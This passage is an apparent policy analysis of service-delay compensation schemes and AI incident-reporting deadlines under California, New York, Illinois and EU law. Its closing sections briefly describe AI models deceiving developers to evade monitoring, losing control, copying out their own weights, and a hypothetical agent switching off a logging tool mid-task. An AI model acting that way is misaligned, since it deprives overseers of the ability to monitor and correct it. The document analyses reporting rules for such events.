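3. The passenger must submit a request within nine months of the departure date. Suppose the airline receives it on 10 December.
4. The airline has 30 calendar days, until 9 January 2028, to pay by bank transfer or explain its refusal.
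5. If it does not pay, the passenger can complain to the airline, and after that go to an outside dispute body or a court.

The drafters defined arrival time carefully because a few minutes can decide whether a passenger is owed €400. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that a plane arrives when its doors open, rather than when its wheels touch the runway. The new text instead uses the time when the aircraft is at its stand with the parking brakes on.

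They also stopped airlines from moving the starting point. If an airline postpones a flight less than 14 days before departure, the delay still counts from the arrival time on the original ticket. Otherwise an airline expecting a four-hour delay could change the timetable the night before and count as on time. OpenAI's disclosure tracks have no equivalent protection.

Other payments in the same regulation need no claim. An airline that refuses a passenger a seat must pay compensation within seven days. One that moves a passenger to a cheaper class must automatically refund between 30% and 75% of the flight price within 14 days. In both cases the airline made the decision and has little to dispute. The cause of a late flight is often disputed, and lawmakers require the passenger to claim. The Commission must report by October 2031 on whether further automation is feasible, so automatic payment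 for delays is some way off.

### Excuses

Every guarantee needs some exceptions, since an airline won't fly through a volcanic ash cloud no matter how much it would owe for the delay. But the provider is usually the first to judge whether an exception applies, so a loosely worded one can let a late provider decide whether it owes anything.

Madhya Pradesh's law has the loosest wording. "Sufficient and reasonable cause" for a delay could include a flood, a sick clerk or a backlog, and officials learn what counts case by case. However, a senior official makes that decision, rather than the official who was late.

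British energy companies have a list of exemptions from their service standards. A National Grid guide to the standards for new connections mentions exceptional circumstances, events beyond the company's control, industrial action and the actions of third parties. Some of these are broad. For example, the guide's summary includes industrial action without qualification, even though a company has some influence over whether its own staff strike.

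British rules on power cuts often give distributors a longer deadline after a severe storm instead of exempting them. In normal weather a distributor generally has 12 hours to restore supply. After a severe storm it has 24 or 48 hours, depending on how many faults the storm caused, and then it has to pay compensation. This seems better than a plain exemption, because a storm justifies some delay but not a delay of two weeks.

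The EU has the most developed test. An airline escapes payment only if it proves each of the following:

- The event was not part of the normal running of an airline.
- The event was beyond the airline's actual control.
- The event directly caused the disruption.
- The airline could not have avoided the disruption even by taking all reasonable measures.

If the plane from Madrid left late because the crew had not turned up, a storm over Warsaw that morning would not excuse the airline, because the storm did not cause the delay. Crew shortages do not count as extraordinary circumstances, according to Mondaq's *Strengthening EU Air Passenger Rights* (2026). A strike by the airline's own staff counts only if the strikers demand something that public authorities alone can grant.

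The reform adds a list of events that meet the first two conditions, such as natural disasters, airspace closures and hidden manufacturing defects revealed by the manufacturer or an authority. In January 2026 Parliament wanted a closed list, but the final version is open. An airline can still argue that an unlisted event was extraordinary, though it must name the event and give its reasons. A closed list would have made refusals easier to check, but it would also have penalised airlines for disasters of a kind nobody had thought to list. The Commission will review the list every five years, which may be too slow to make up for an omission.

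The reform exempts all flights within Greenland from the compensation rules because the island has severe weather and few people. This exemption is blunt, but passengers can know about it before they buy a ticket.

### Automatic and claimed payment

Before the telecoms scheme began, only around one in seven customers with a late repair, a late installation or a missed appointment received any compensation, according to the Communications Consumer Panel's *Broadband and landline auto-compensation from Monday 1 April* (2019). In 2024 the scheme's members made about a million payments worth more than £63 million, ISPreview reports. These totals do not measure the share of affected customers who are now compensated, but a member that follows the rules should be paying nearly all of those the scheme covers.

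Air passengers still have to claim compensation, and many do not. The Mondaq article on strengthening passenger rights cites studies in which only 38% of eligible passengers had exercised their rights. The article does not identify the studies, and the figure may also cover rights such as rerouting and meals, so it is only a rough guide to how many people claim compensation.

Requiring people to claim compensation lowers the average penalty a company pays. If 38% of passengers on a late flight claimed €400 each, the airline would pay an average of €152 for every passenger it delayed. The reduction is largest when passengers don't know their rights or find the forms tiresome, and the airline has some influence over both. The new 96-hour notice should help inform passengers of their rights, but it does less to make claiming easier, because they still have to fill in a form.

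Claims are useful when they give the provider information it lacks, as with the missing router or the single house without power. But an airline knows when its plane arrived and who was on it. The reasons for making passengers claim are that the airline's excuse may be disputed and that paying passengers is difficult in practice. The law could handle disputed excuses by requiring airlines to pay unless they send a reasoned refusal within the 30 days.

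### Who pays, who acts and who decides

The table compares the four arrangements. The energy column uses the smart meter standard, and the airline column uses the rules that will apply from October 2027.

| | Madhya Pradesh | British energy | British telecoms | EU flight delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The late official, through a penalty | The supplier | The provider | The airline that operated the flight |
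| Trigger | A complete application | A request for an appointment | A reported fault | The arrival time on the ticket |
| Time limit | Varies by service | Six weeks | Two full working days | Three hours |
| Sum | Up to 5,000 rupees | £40 | £10.34 a day | €250, €400 or €600 |
| Who must act to get the money | The applicant, through two appeals | The supplier | The provider | The passenger, by filing a claim |
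| Excuse | Sufficient and reasonable cause | Faults outside the supplier's control | Exceptions in the members' code | Extraordinary circumstances |
| Discretion that survives | Which services to cover, whether to penalise, whether to compensate | The supplier's first view of who was at fault | Whether to join | The airline's first view of its own excuse |

India's scheme is the only one in which an individual pays. In the others, the organisation pays no matter which employee caused the delay, and its managers can then decide whether to hire more engineers or accept the cost. An airline pays even when someone else contributed to the delay, unless it can prove extraordinary circumstances, so the passenger deals with one company and does not have to find out who was at fault. The 2026 text preserves the airline's right to recover the money from an airport or another third party.

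Every scheme leaves some discretion, but it matters much less when payment is the normal result. A British supplier that says nothing about a late appointment breaches a second deadline within ten working days. In Madhya Pradesh, by contrast, an official who stays silent pays nothing until the applicant has pursued the matter to a second appeal. Whether the schemes make services faster depends partly on whether anyone enforces them.

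### Customers, countable events and accounts

These guarantees are cheap to run because the provider can usually identify the person who waited. An energy supplier has a contract with the household, and an airline has a list of the passengers on each flight. Customers don't have to prove that they were affected or show how much the delay hurt them. A retired couple and a day trader get the same £10.34 for a day without broadband, although the trader probably lost more.

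Lateness is also easy to measure. The schemes count days and hours from a recorded event, and mostly don't assess the quality of the service. The telecoms standard comes closest to doing so, because the provider must "fully" fix the fault, but the customer can tell whether the broadband works. Outsiders often hold part of the record too. Customers know when they reported a fault, and anyone can look up when a flight landed.

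Payment is simplest where the provider already has an account to credit. A supplier or a broadband company can take £40 off the next bill. Airlines often can't do this, because many passengers book through an agent who holds their details. Mondaq's analysis for airlines says it "remains to be seen" how the new automatic ticket refunds will work for such bookings.

A late AI incident report would be as easy to count as a late repair, but there may be no customer to compensate. If an AI agent entered a hospital's computers, for example, the patients could be at risk, and few of them would have an account with the company that built the agent. A legislature copying these schemes would have to decide who receives the money, or choose a consequence other than a payment.

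## Do deadlines and compensation change behaviour?

Studies of airlines, land offices and hospitals suggest that deadlines make organisations somewhat faster when lateness has a consequence. There is less evidence that people end up better off, and some of the recorded improvement is false. Nobody can yet measure how compensation affects late AI safety work, because none of the AI companies' promises with deadlines includes a payment.

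A deadline can have three effects that are easy to confuse. It can speed up work, improve outcomes, or only make the record look better. Suppose an ambulance service must reach emergencies within eight minutes. Crews may arrive sooner, more patients may survive, or a clerk may change a recorded time of 8 minutes 40 seconds to 7 minutes 55. Official response times would improve whether crews arrived sooner or the clerk altered the record, and they would not show whether anyone had survived as a result.

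### Faster performance

The clearest test of compensation comes from the EU's fixed payments for late flights. The rules cover every flight that leaves an EU airport, but they cover flights into the EU only if an EU airline operates them. French and American airlines both owe compensation for a long delay on a flight from Paris to New York, but only the French airline owes it on a flight from New York to Paris.

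*Consumer Rights Improve Service Quality* (Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski, 2018) used this difference to compare airlines flying the same routes in the same period. The sample covered the 15 busiest airport pairs linking the EU with the rest of the world, plus some routes outside the rules, from November 2016 to July 2017. On average, flights under the rules had departure delays 4.92 minutes shorter and arrival delays 3.90 minutes shorter. They were also 5% more likely to arrive within 15 minutes of the scheduled time. The reduction in departure delay is small for one passenger but large relative to the average on international routes, which was about ten minutes.

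The airlines' flights also left more punctually, and airlines under the rules ran tighter schedules than their unregulated competitors, so the improvement did not come from padding timetables. Delays fell generally, not just on flights close to the three-hour limit at which compensation starts, probably because even a short delay can make passengers miss a connection and reach their destination hours late. The effect was largest on the routes with the least competition, where delays fell by 7.78 minutes, compared with 2.53 minutes on the most competitive routes. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski (2023) also found a stronger effect among long-established airlines.

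These were busy intercontinental routes with many connecting passengers, so the result may not hold for short direct flights. Average punctuality improved, but the number of extreme delays did not clearly fall. This seriously limits how well the result applies to AI incidents, where the worst cases matter most.

Airlines dispute that compensation works at all. Reynaert (2025), writing for the industry body IATA in *APRA Report Relies on Flawed Comparators and Ignores Long-Term Delay Trends*, argues that European delays have risen since the rules began, mainly because of crowded airspace. Delays can rise everywhere and still be shorter than they would have been without compensation, so this does not refute the comparison between airlines. Reynaert also argues that the three-hour limit makes airlines favour flights about to reach it over flights already past it. Airlines do have this incentive,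 because an airline that already owes €400 saves little by hurrying, but Reynaert gives no figures on how often this happens.

An airline can also avoid compensation by flying less. The airline association ERA reports that Tus Airways, a small carrier, paid €950,000 in compensation in 2018 on a turnover of €18 million. The next year it cancelled routes with uncertain profits or a high risk of delay. This may well have improved its punctuality, but passengers on those routes lost their flights.

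Showing officials and their supervisors how often work is late can also reduce delays, without any payment. *Information Systems, Service Delivery, and Corruption* (Mattsson, 2025) describes an experiment with 311 land offices in Bangladesh, about 60% of the country's total. The government gives each office 45 working days to record a change of ownership, but offices in the comparison group met that limit for only 56% of applications. In 155 randomly chosen offices, the official in charge and their supervisors received a monthly scorecard. It showed how many applications the office had finished on time, how many were overdue and how the office ranked against others, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down symbol. The scorecards did not affect anyone's pay, and applicants never saw them.

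Over 16 months and more than a million applications, the scorecards raised the share finished on time by 6 percentage points, or 11%, and cut processing times by about 13%. Nearly all of the gain came from offices that started out slower than the median. Officials in those offices also became 17 percentage points less likely to be promoted by the end of the experiment, which suggests that supervisors acted on the scorecards.

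Officials in India seem to have responded similarly. In *Updating the State*, Dodge, Neggers and colleagues (2021) gave randomly chosen officials in two states an app that showed which payments to workers on a public employment scheme were pending and who was responsible. Mattsson notes that the weakest performers improved most there too. Neither experiment tests India's service guarantee laws, which threaten late officials with a fine. To judge those laws, we would need to know how often officials pay the fines and how often applicants receive any of the money.

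### Better outcomes

The best evidence that a deadline can save lives comes from English hospitals. Since 2004, emergency departments have had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. The target was 98% of patients at first and 95% from 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned on average for treating one. The patients who had waited received no compensation, but managers who kept missing the target risked losing their jobs.

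Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. Because they had no hospitals without the target to compare with, and no systematic records from before it began, they used a large spike in the number of patients leaving just before four hours. They estimated the distribution of waits without the spike and compared it with the real one, which economists call a bunching method. For patients in the affected range, the target shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8%, and deaths within 30 days fell by 14%, or about four per thousand patients. After a year the reduction in deaths was about 3%.

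Doctors also admitted more patients, because an admission ends the measured wait. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, but the additional patients received little extra treatment on the wards, so many of these admissions seem to have been made mainly to meet the deadline. Even so, they helped to raise the cost of care by about 5%.

This left shorter waits and extra admissions as the two possible reasons for the fall in deaths. Patients with the most serious conditions had the largest cuts in waiting time but no larger rise in admissions than other patients, and their death rates fell the most. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell by about as much. Both patterns suggest that shorter waits caused the fall in deaths.

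The method assumes that patients hurried out before four hours resembled those who stayed longer. The hurried patients were similar in age but had slightly worse health records, which would make the estimated benefit too small if anything. The estimate also leaves out the staff and computer systems that hospitals added because of the target, so it covers only part of the policy's effect.

Faster processing did not reduce bribery in Bangladesh, where applicants often pay bribes and many observers had hoped that speed would give them less reason to. Mattsson's survey of 112 of the offices found that bribes rose by an average of 15%, which could be chance. In offices that were already fast, bribes rose by 38% with no improvement in speed. His explanation is that a good scorecard protected an official's reputation, which made taking more money less risky. The difference between fast and slow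 offices is statistically weak, and other explanations remain possible. Mattsson values the time saved at roughly $9.7 million a year and the additional bribes at $6.6 million.

Data breach laws are a closer match for AI incident reporting. American states require companies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal information. The warning lets people protect themselves, and the embarrassment gives companies a reason to improve their security. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates the laws' effect on identity theft using records from the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. An early draft compared states with and without a law from 2002 to 2007 and found that the laws reduced identity theft by about 2% on average, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The published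 study extended the data to 2009, according to The Journalist's Resource.

The early figure of a 2% fall in all identity theft understates the laws' effect on the thefts they could prevent. Company breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so a 2% fall in the total would be about 6% of the thefts within the laws' scope. Notices may also have prompted more victims to spot and report fraud, which would hide some of the benefit.

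Researchers still disagree about how much breach notification laws achieve. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) takes the evidence to show that they reduce identity theft, but warns that companies may not comply without oversight and that those with weak security may not notice a breach at all. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled". These studies test whether a duty to disclose helps, but they don't compare short deadlines with long ones.

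### Better-looking records

In the early 2000s the English health service combined published targets with star ratings, and managers with poor results could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares this system of "targets and terror" with Soviet production quotas. Reported performance improved dramatically. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had such ratings.

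Some of the reported improvement was false, and some of it left other patients worse off. The table lists tactics and warning signs from Bevan and Hood's account, with a hypothetical AI equivalent for each.

| Target | What happened in some places | What an AI company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Ambulance services "corrected" slower times to under 8 minutes | Backdate a report or postdate the discovery |
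| The same target | Services classed anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of calls as life-threatening | Decide that an event falls below the reporting threshold |
| Deal with emergency patients within 4 hours | Patients waited in ambulances outside until the hospital was ready to start the clock | Put off the meeting that would confirm an incident |
| Find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours | Staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds | File a report with almost nothing in it |
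| See new eye patients promptly | A hospital cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments | Move staff from fixing the fault to writing the report |

Inspectors found altered response times in a third of ambulance services. The eye clinic's tactic did the most harm. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their sight after the hospital delayed their follow-up care. The hospital did see new patients sooner, so an audit of the target alone would have found nothing wrong.

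Patients also reported longer waits than the official figures showed. In 2004/05, hospitals officially dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported such a short wait. Gruber and colleagues found much less false recording in their later data, with signs of it in under 1% of records. They looked for suspicious patterns in the last digit of the waiting time, so they would not have caught a hospital that kept patients in ambulances outside. In any case, false recording does not rule out a real improvement, since hospitals can treat patients faster and still exaggerate how much faster.

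Publishing performance figures can also lead companies to game the measure, even without a penalty. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski cite research on an American programme that publishes the share of each airline's flights arriving within 15 minutes of schedule. Average delays did not fall. Instead, airlines lengthened their scheduled flight times and hurried flights that were about to miss the cutoff. A heavy penalty can reduce the conduct it targets without fixing the wider problem. When American regulators introduced fines of up to $27,500 per passenger for keeping people on a stationary plane for hours, reported cases fell from nearly 700 in a year to 20. But the fines did not reduce total delays, because an airline could let everyone off, wait, and board them again.

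Gaming is easiest where the organisation under pressure also keeps the records. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the English figures, many of which came from the hospitals and ambulance services that the government was rating. In Bangladesh, a central computer system logged each application, and Mattsson found no cluster of cases finished just before day 45 and little sign that offices were turning away difficult applications. That is only one experiment, but it supports having deadlines tracked by someone other than the organisation that must meet them.

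### Why people do not claim

Companies do not need to game a compensation rule if the people owed money never claim it. Many air passengers never do, which the consumer group BEUC (2025) blames on slow and burdensome procedures. The European Parliamentary Research Service describes awareness and enforcement as limited. Drake (2019) attributes airlines' non-compliance mainly to the design of the 2004 regulation, and adds that weak national enforcement and the airlines' own resistance made the problem worse.

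Flights still became more punctual, partly because of claims agencies. These firms pursue an airline for a passenger, threaten to sue if it doesn't pay, and keep a share of the money. They can do this because the sums are large and the ticket price does not cap them. An agency that kept a quarter would earn €100 from a €400 flight claim, but only £10 from the £40 that a British energy supplier owes for a late smart meter appointment. That would hardly cover the cost of sending a letter and chasing the reply. Neither the customer nor an agency has much reason to pursue a small payment, so it has to be automatic.

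Reynaert complains that the agencies are unregulated and profit from disruption. Passengers do lose part of their compensation to the agencies, but airlines could remove most of their business by paying passengers without being asked.

When few eligible people claim compensation, lateness costs a company less, but a deadline can still change its behaviour. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski cite an estimate that the EU rules cost airlines more than 0.6% of their revenue, which was apparently enough to change how they operated.

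### What could carry over to AI companies

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that when a task can be dated and counted, people finish it sooner if someone with power over them can see that it is late. Filing an incident report is such a task. The officials in Bangladesh faced no fine, but their supervisors saw the figures and could affect their careers. A regulator that received a log of every AI incident and its dates might get some of the same effect if it had comparable influence over the company.

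The flight study also gives a reason to expect gains where competition is weak. Customers can rarely tell whether an AI company finished its safety work on time, so they can't reward companies that do. If companies have therefore put little effort into punctuality, the first improvements may be easy. This extrapolates from airlines, though xAI's late safety framework is consistent with it.

AI companies could easily use the same tactics to game a target. Ambulance services could disagree about which calls were life-threatening, even though many calls were alike. AI incidents vary far more, and the company usually learns of them first.

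Other findings depend on large numbers of similar events. An airline that runs hundreds of flights a day can work out what delays cost it and add spare aircraft or crews as long as each addition saves more than it costs. An AI company may have only a few reportable incidents a year, each different from the last, so it has less to learn from and may treat a modest payment as a one-off expense.

Cheating is also harder to detect when there are few cases. Inspectors could spot altered ambulance times because so many calls clustered just under eight minutes. OpenAI's first set of reports under its new framework covered six cases, too few for a statistical test to find a suspicious cluster of dates. Someone would have to check each case against the company's internal messages and logs.

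The least certain assumption is that faster work would produce better outcomes. An emergency patient benefits directly from earlier treatment, but an early incident report helps only if the recipient acts on it, and the modest results of data breach laws suggest that the benefit can be small. A deadline for safety evaluations also carries the risk that staff will meet it by testing less. The four-hour target could have made doctors careless in the same way, but they ordered slightly more tests. When they ran out of time, they could admit a patient, which ended the timed period while the patient's care continued. An evaluation deadline would need a similar option, such as letting a company file an unfinished result on time if it withholds the model until testing is complete.

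## How quickly must AI companies report incidents?

As of 5 December 2026, a company that builds frontier AI models has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, and it must report a serious incident to the European Union "without undue delay". Starting on 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. However, the state laws cover very few events. An AI agent could steal hundreds of millions of dollars without triggering a reporting deadline in any of the three states. The company is also usually the first to decide whether a reportable incident has happened.

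### Three state laws, one definition

California, New York and Illinois all put the duty to report on frontier developers, and they define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm. This means a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
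- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If a developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

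New York's governor signed a first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an agreed revision on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the revised law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, companies have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger and sets a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

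The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same time limits and maximum penalties, but its parts take effect at different times. Safety frameworks and outside audits become mandatory on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The reporting section has no separate start date, so it takes effect on the Act's general start date, 1 January 2027.

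The penalties are weak in all three states. They apply only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers have the same deadline but face no penalty under these Acts for missing it. For a large developer, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The maximum is also the same whether a report is one day late or six months late.

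In New York and Illinois, a large developer that operates without filing a statement of its ownership and contact details can owe $1,000 for each day it goes without one. The state office can impose this penalty itself after a hearing. Failing to report an incident on time carries no daily penalty, and enforcing that requirement takes a lawsuit.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's legislature reasoned that details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public will instead get an annual summary with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a particular company reported on time.

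### Two European duties

The EU AI Act contains two separate duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include frontier models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

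Both duties concern serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definition: an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms. The first is death or serious harm to someone's health, and a single death is enough, whatever the system was doing at the time. The others are serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

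Under Article 73, the company that provides the system must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. It must report as soon as it establishes a reasonably likely link between the system and the harm, and no later than 2 days after becoming aware of an infrastructure incident, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. The duty was due to start in August 2026. That year the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect.

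Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that this sets no fixed period. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

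A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies the missing numbers. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within these limits, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out
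- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

A power cut must be reported sooner than a death, plausibly because a disruption to infrastructure can still be spreading and the authorities can do more about it in the first two days.

The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Missing one of the code's deadlines does not automatically break the Act, but a signatory that took three weeks to report a death would struggle to argue that it acted "without undue delay", as the Act requires. If a company never signed the code, the AI Office can rely only on the Act's wording.

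The table sets the five regimes side by side.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU general-purpose models | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligor | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
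| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident; the code adds cybersecurity breaches | Serious incident |
| Trigger | Discovery | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Under the code, awareness of the model's involvement | A likely causal link; outer limit runs from awareness |
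| Time limit | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Immediately, and within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
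| Publicity | Confidential; annual summary | Confidential; annual summary | Confidential; annual summary | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Set by each member state |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission | National authorities |

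In all three states, companies report imminent danger to whichever authority suits the incident, and they have to work out which one that is.

### When the clock starts

These deadlines all run from when the company discovers the incident, because it can't report something it doesn't know about. But this gives a company with poor monitoring more time. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. All three states also let members of the public report incidents, but such a report doesn't in itself start the developer's deadline.

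Discovery can also mean several things. Suppose a developer loses control of an AI agent on Monday 1 March 2027, and someone is injured as a result. At 9:00 on Wednesday 10 March, an engineer reading the logs finds enough evidence to believe that this happened. A company committee confirms it on 24 March.

- In Illinois, the report is due by 9:00 on Saturday 13 March, since the 72 hours include the weekend.
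- In California, it is due on 25 March if the engineer made the discovery, or on 8 April if only the committee could.
- Under the EU code, a serious injury would have to be reported by 25 March, counting from the engineer's reading of the logs.

New York nearly adopted the version most generous to developers. Under the governor's memo on the original bill, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours would have started when the developer had "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. In the example, the report would have been due on 27 March, and a committee could have delayed it further by repeatedly postponing its meeting, much as English hospitals delayed the start of their time limit by leaving patients in ambulances.

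The final text closed most of this gap. A developer in New York must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one did. The sensible reading is that whichever comes first starts the clock, although a company's lawyers could argue that meeting either deadline is enough. Illinois dropped the determination and counts only from when the developer learns the facts. Illinois's wording is better because a court can reconstruct from emails and logs what the company knew and when.

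The reporting forms in all three states must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. They don't have to include the date the company discovered the incident, which the deadline depends on, so a state office might not be able to tell from the report alone whether it was late. The Commission's template for general-purpose models does ask for a date of detection, according to Sidhu and colleagues, although it doesn't formally define the term. Adding a line for the discovery date to the state forms would be an easy improvement.

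A requirement to report "without undue delay" can be stricter than a fixed deadline, because a company that could have reported within an hour may be in breach by the next day. It also allows more time for difficult cases without a written exception. But nobody knows in advance when the time runs out, so the company first decides for itself how long it has, and the AI Office can only disagree afterwards. European lawmakers usually handle this by adding an outer limit in hours or days, as they did in Article 73 but not in Article 55.

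### Harm thresholds and near misses

Three of the four events in the state definition require someone to have suffered harm already, and the thresholds for that harm are uneven. A developer's loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if one person breaks a wrist as a result, but a theft of $900 million by the model, with no injuries, counts only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the definition describes.

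California's SB 53 requires companies to report a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The law uses a wider definition to protect employees who raise concerns, which also covers thefts that lead to property damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticises the law for waiting until harm has happened, but it quotes the wider definition, so the gap in the reporting duty is larger than the paper suggests.

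The 24-hour rule has the same gap because it applies only to critical safety incidents. If someone steals the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, the danger may be imminent, but the theft isn't a critical safety incident under the law until it leads to an injury, so neither deadline applies before then.

Gomez and colleagues argue that some events should trigger a report whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. They list help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. Their model is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox. They would treat an event this way when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm. Weight theft fits well because the developer knows the weights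 are gone but can't see what the thief does with them. If the duty to report depended on the resulting injury, it might never take effect.

A near miss, in which an AI system almost causes harm, is harder to define. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's definition excludes near misses, while established high-risk industries collect them systematically. Gomez and colleagues applied eight criteria, including a near-miss test, to ten incidents. A security hole in a platform for AI agents met the near-miss test, though it had done little damage so far. But an alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not meet the full set of criteria, even though Gomez and colleagues classed it as a near miss. The criteria were meant for deciding when an incident needs an international response, so this is not a direct test of a company's duty to report. It does suggest that adding the words "near miss" to a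 statute would still leave room for dispute about which incidents companies must report.

Some harms also build up from events that are minor on their own. At the peak of one episode, the AI model Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues. The state laws define catastrophic risk by the damage from "a single incident" and have no rule for adding incidents together. By contrast, EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a cause. Those rules also use thresholds that a firm can check from its own records, such as 100,000 affected clients or 24 hours of disruption.

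Psychological harm from chatbots may have no starting point. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring its rate and escalating when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. A deadline could then run from the date on which the measured rate crossed a fixed threshold. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure, which they have not done.

### Models not yet on the market

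Developers usually run their newest models internally, often with fewer safeguards, before anyone else can use them. The state laws apply to these models because they cover any frontier model a developer has trained, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use. Coverage is less certain for a model partway through training, since it becomes a frontier model only after passing 10^26 operations.

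The EU AI Act mostly regulates what companies place on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. It is therefore debatable whether the Act applies when a model causes damage during internal testing, especially if the company never releases the model. In July 2026, OpenAI told the AI Office that its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required a report of that incident but might not require reports of future ones.

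### What a company must know before it reports

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, has made the most direct criticism of the state definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the category for deceptive models, the only one that doesn't require harm. Under that category, a developer has to report only if it concludes that a model used deception against it, that no test was designed to bring this out, and that the episode shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

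Each of these can take weeks to establish. Suppose an AI agent switches off a logging tool during a task. It may have been hiding something, or the tool may have been slowing it down. To find out, the company would need to read the agent's recorded reasoning, rerun the task and look for similar cases. Whether the episode shows a greater risk of catastrophe is partly a matter of opinion. Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of a report is to produce this information, so a law should not require companies to have it before they must report.

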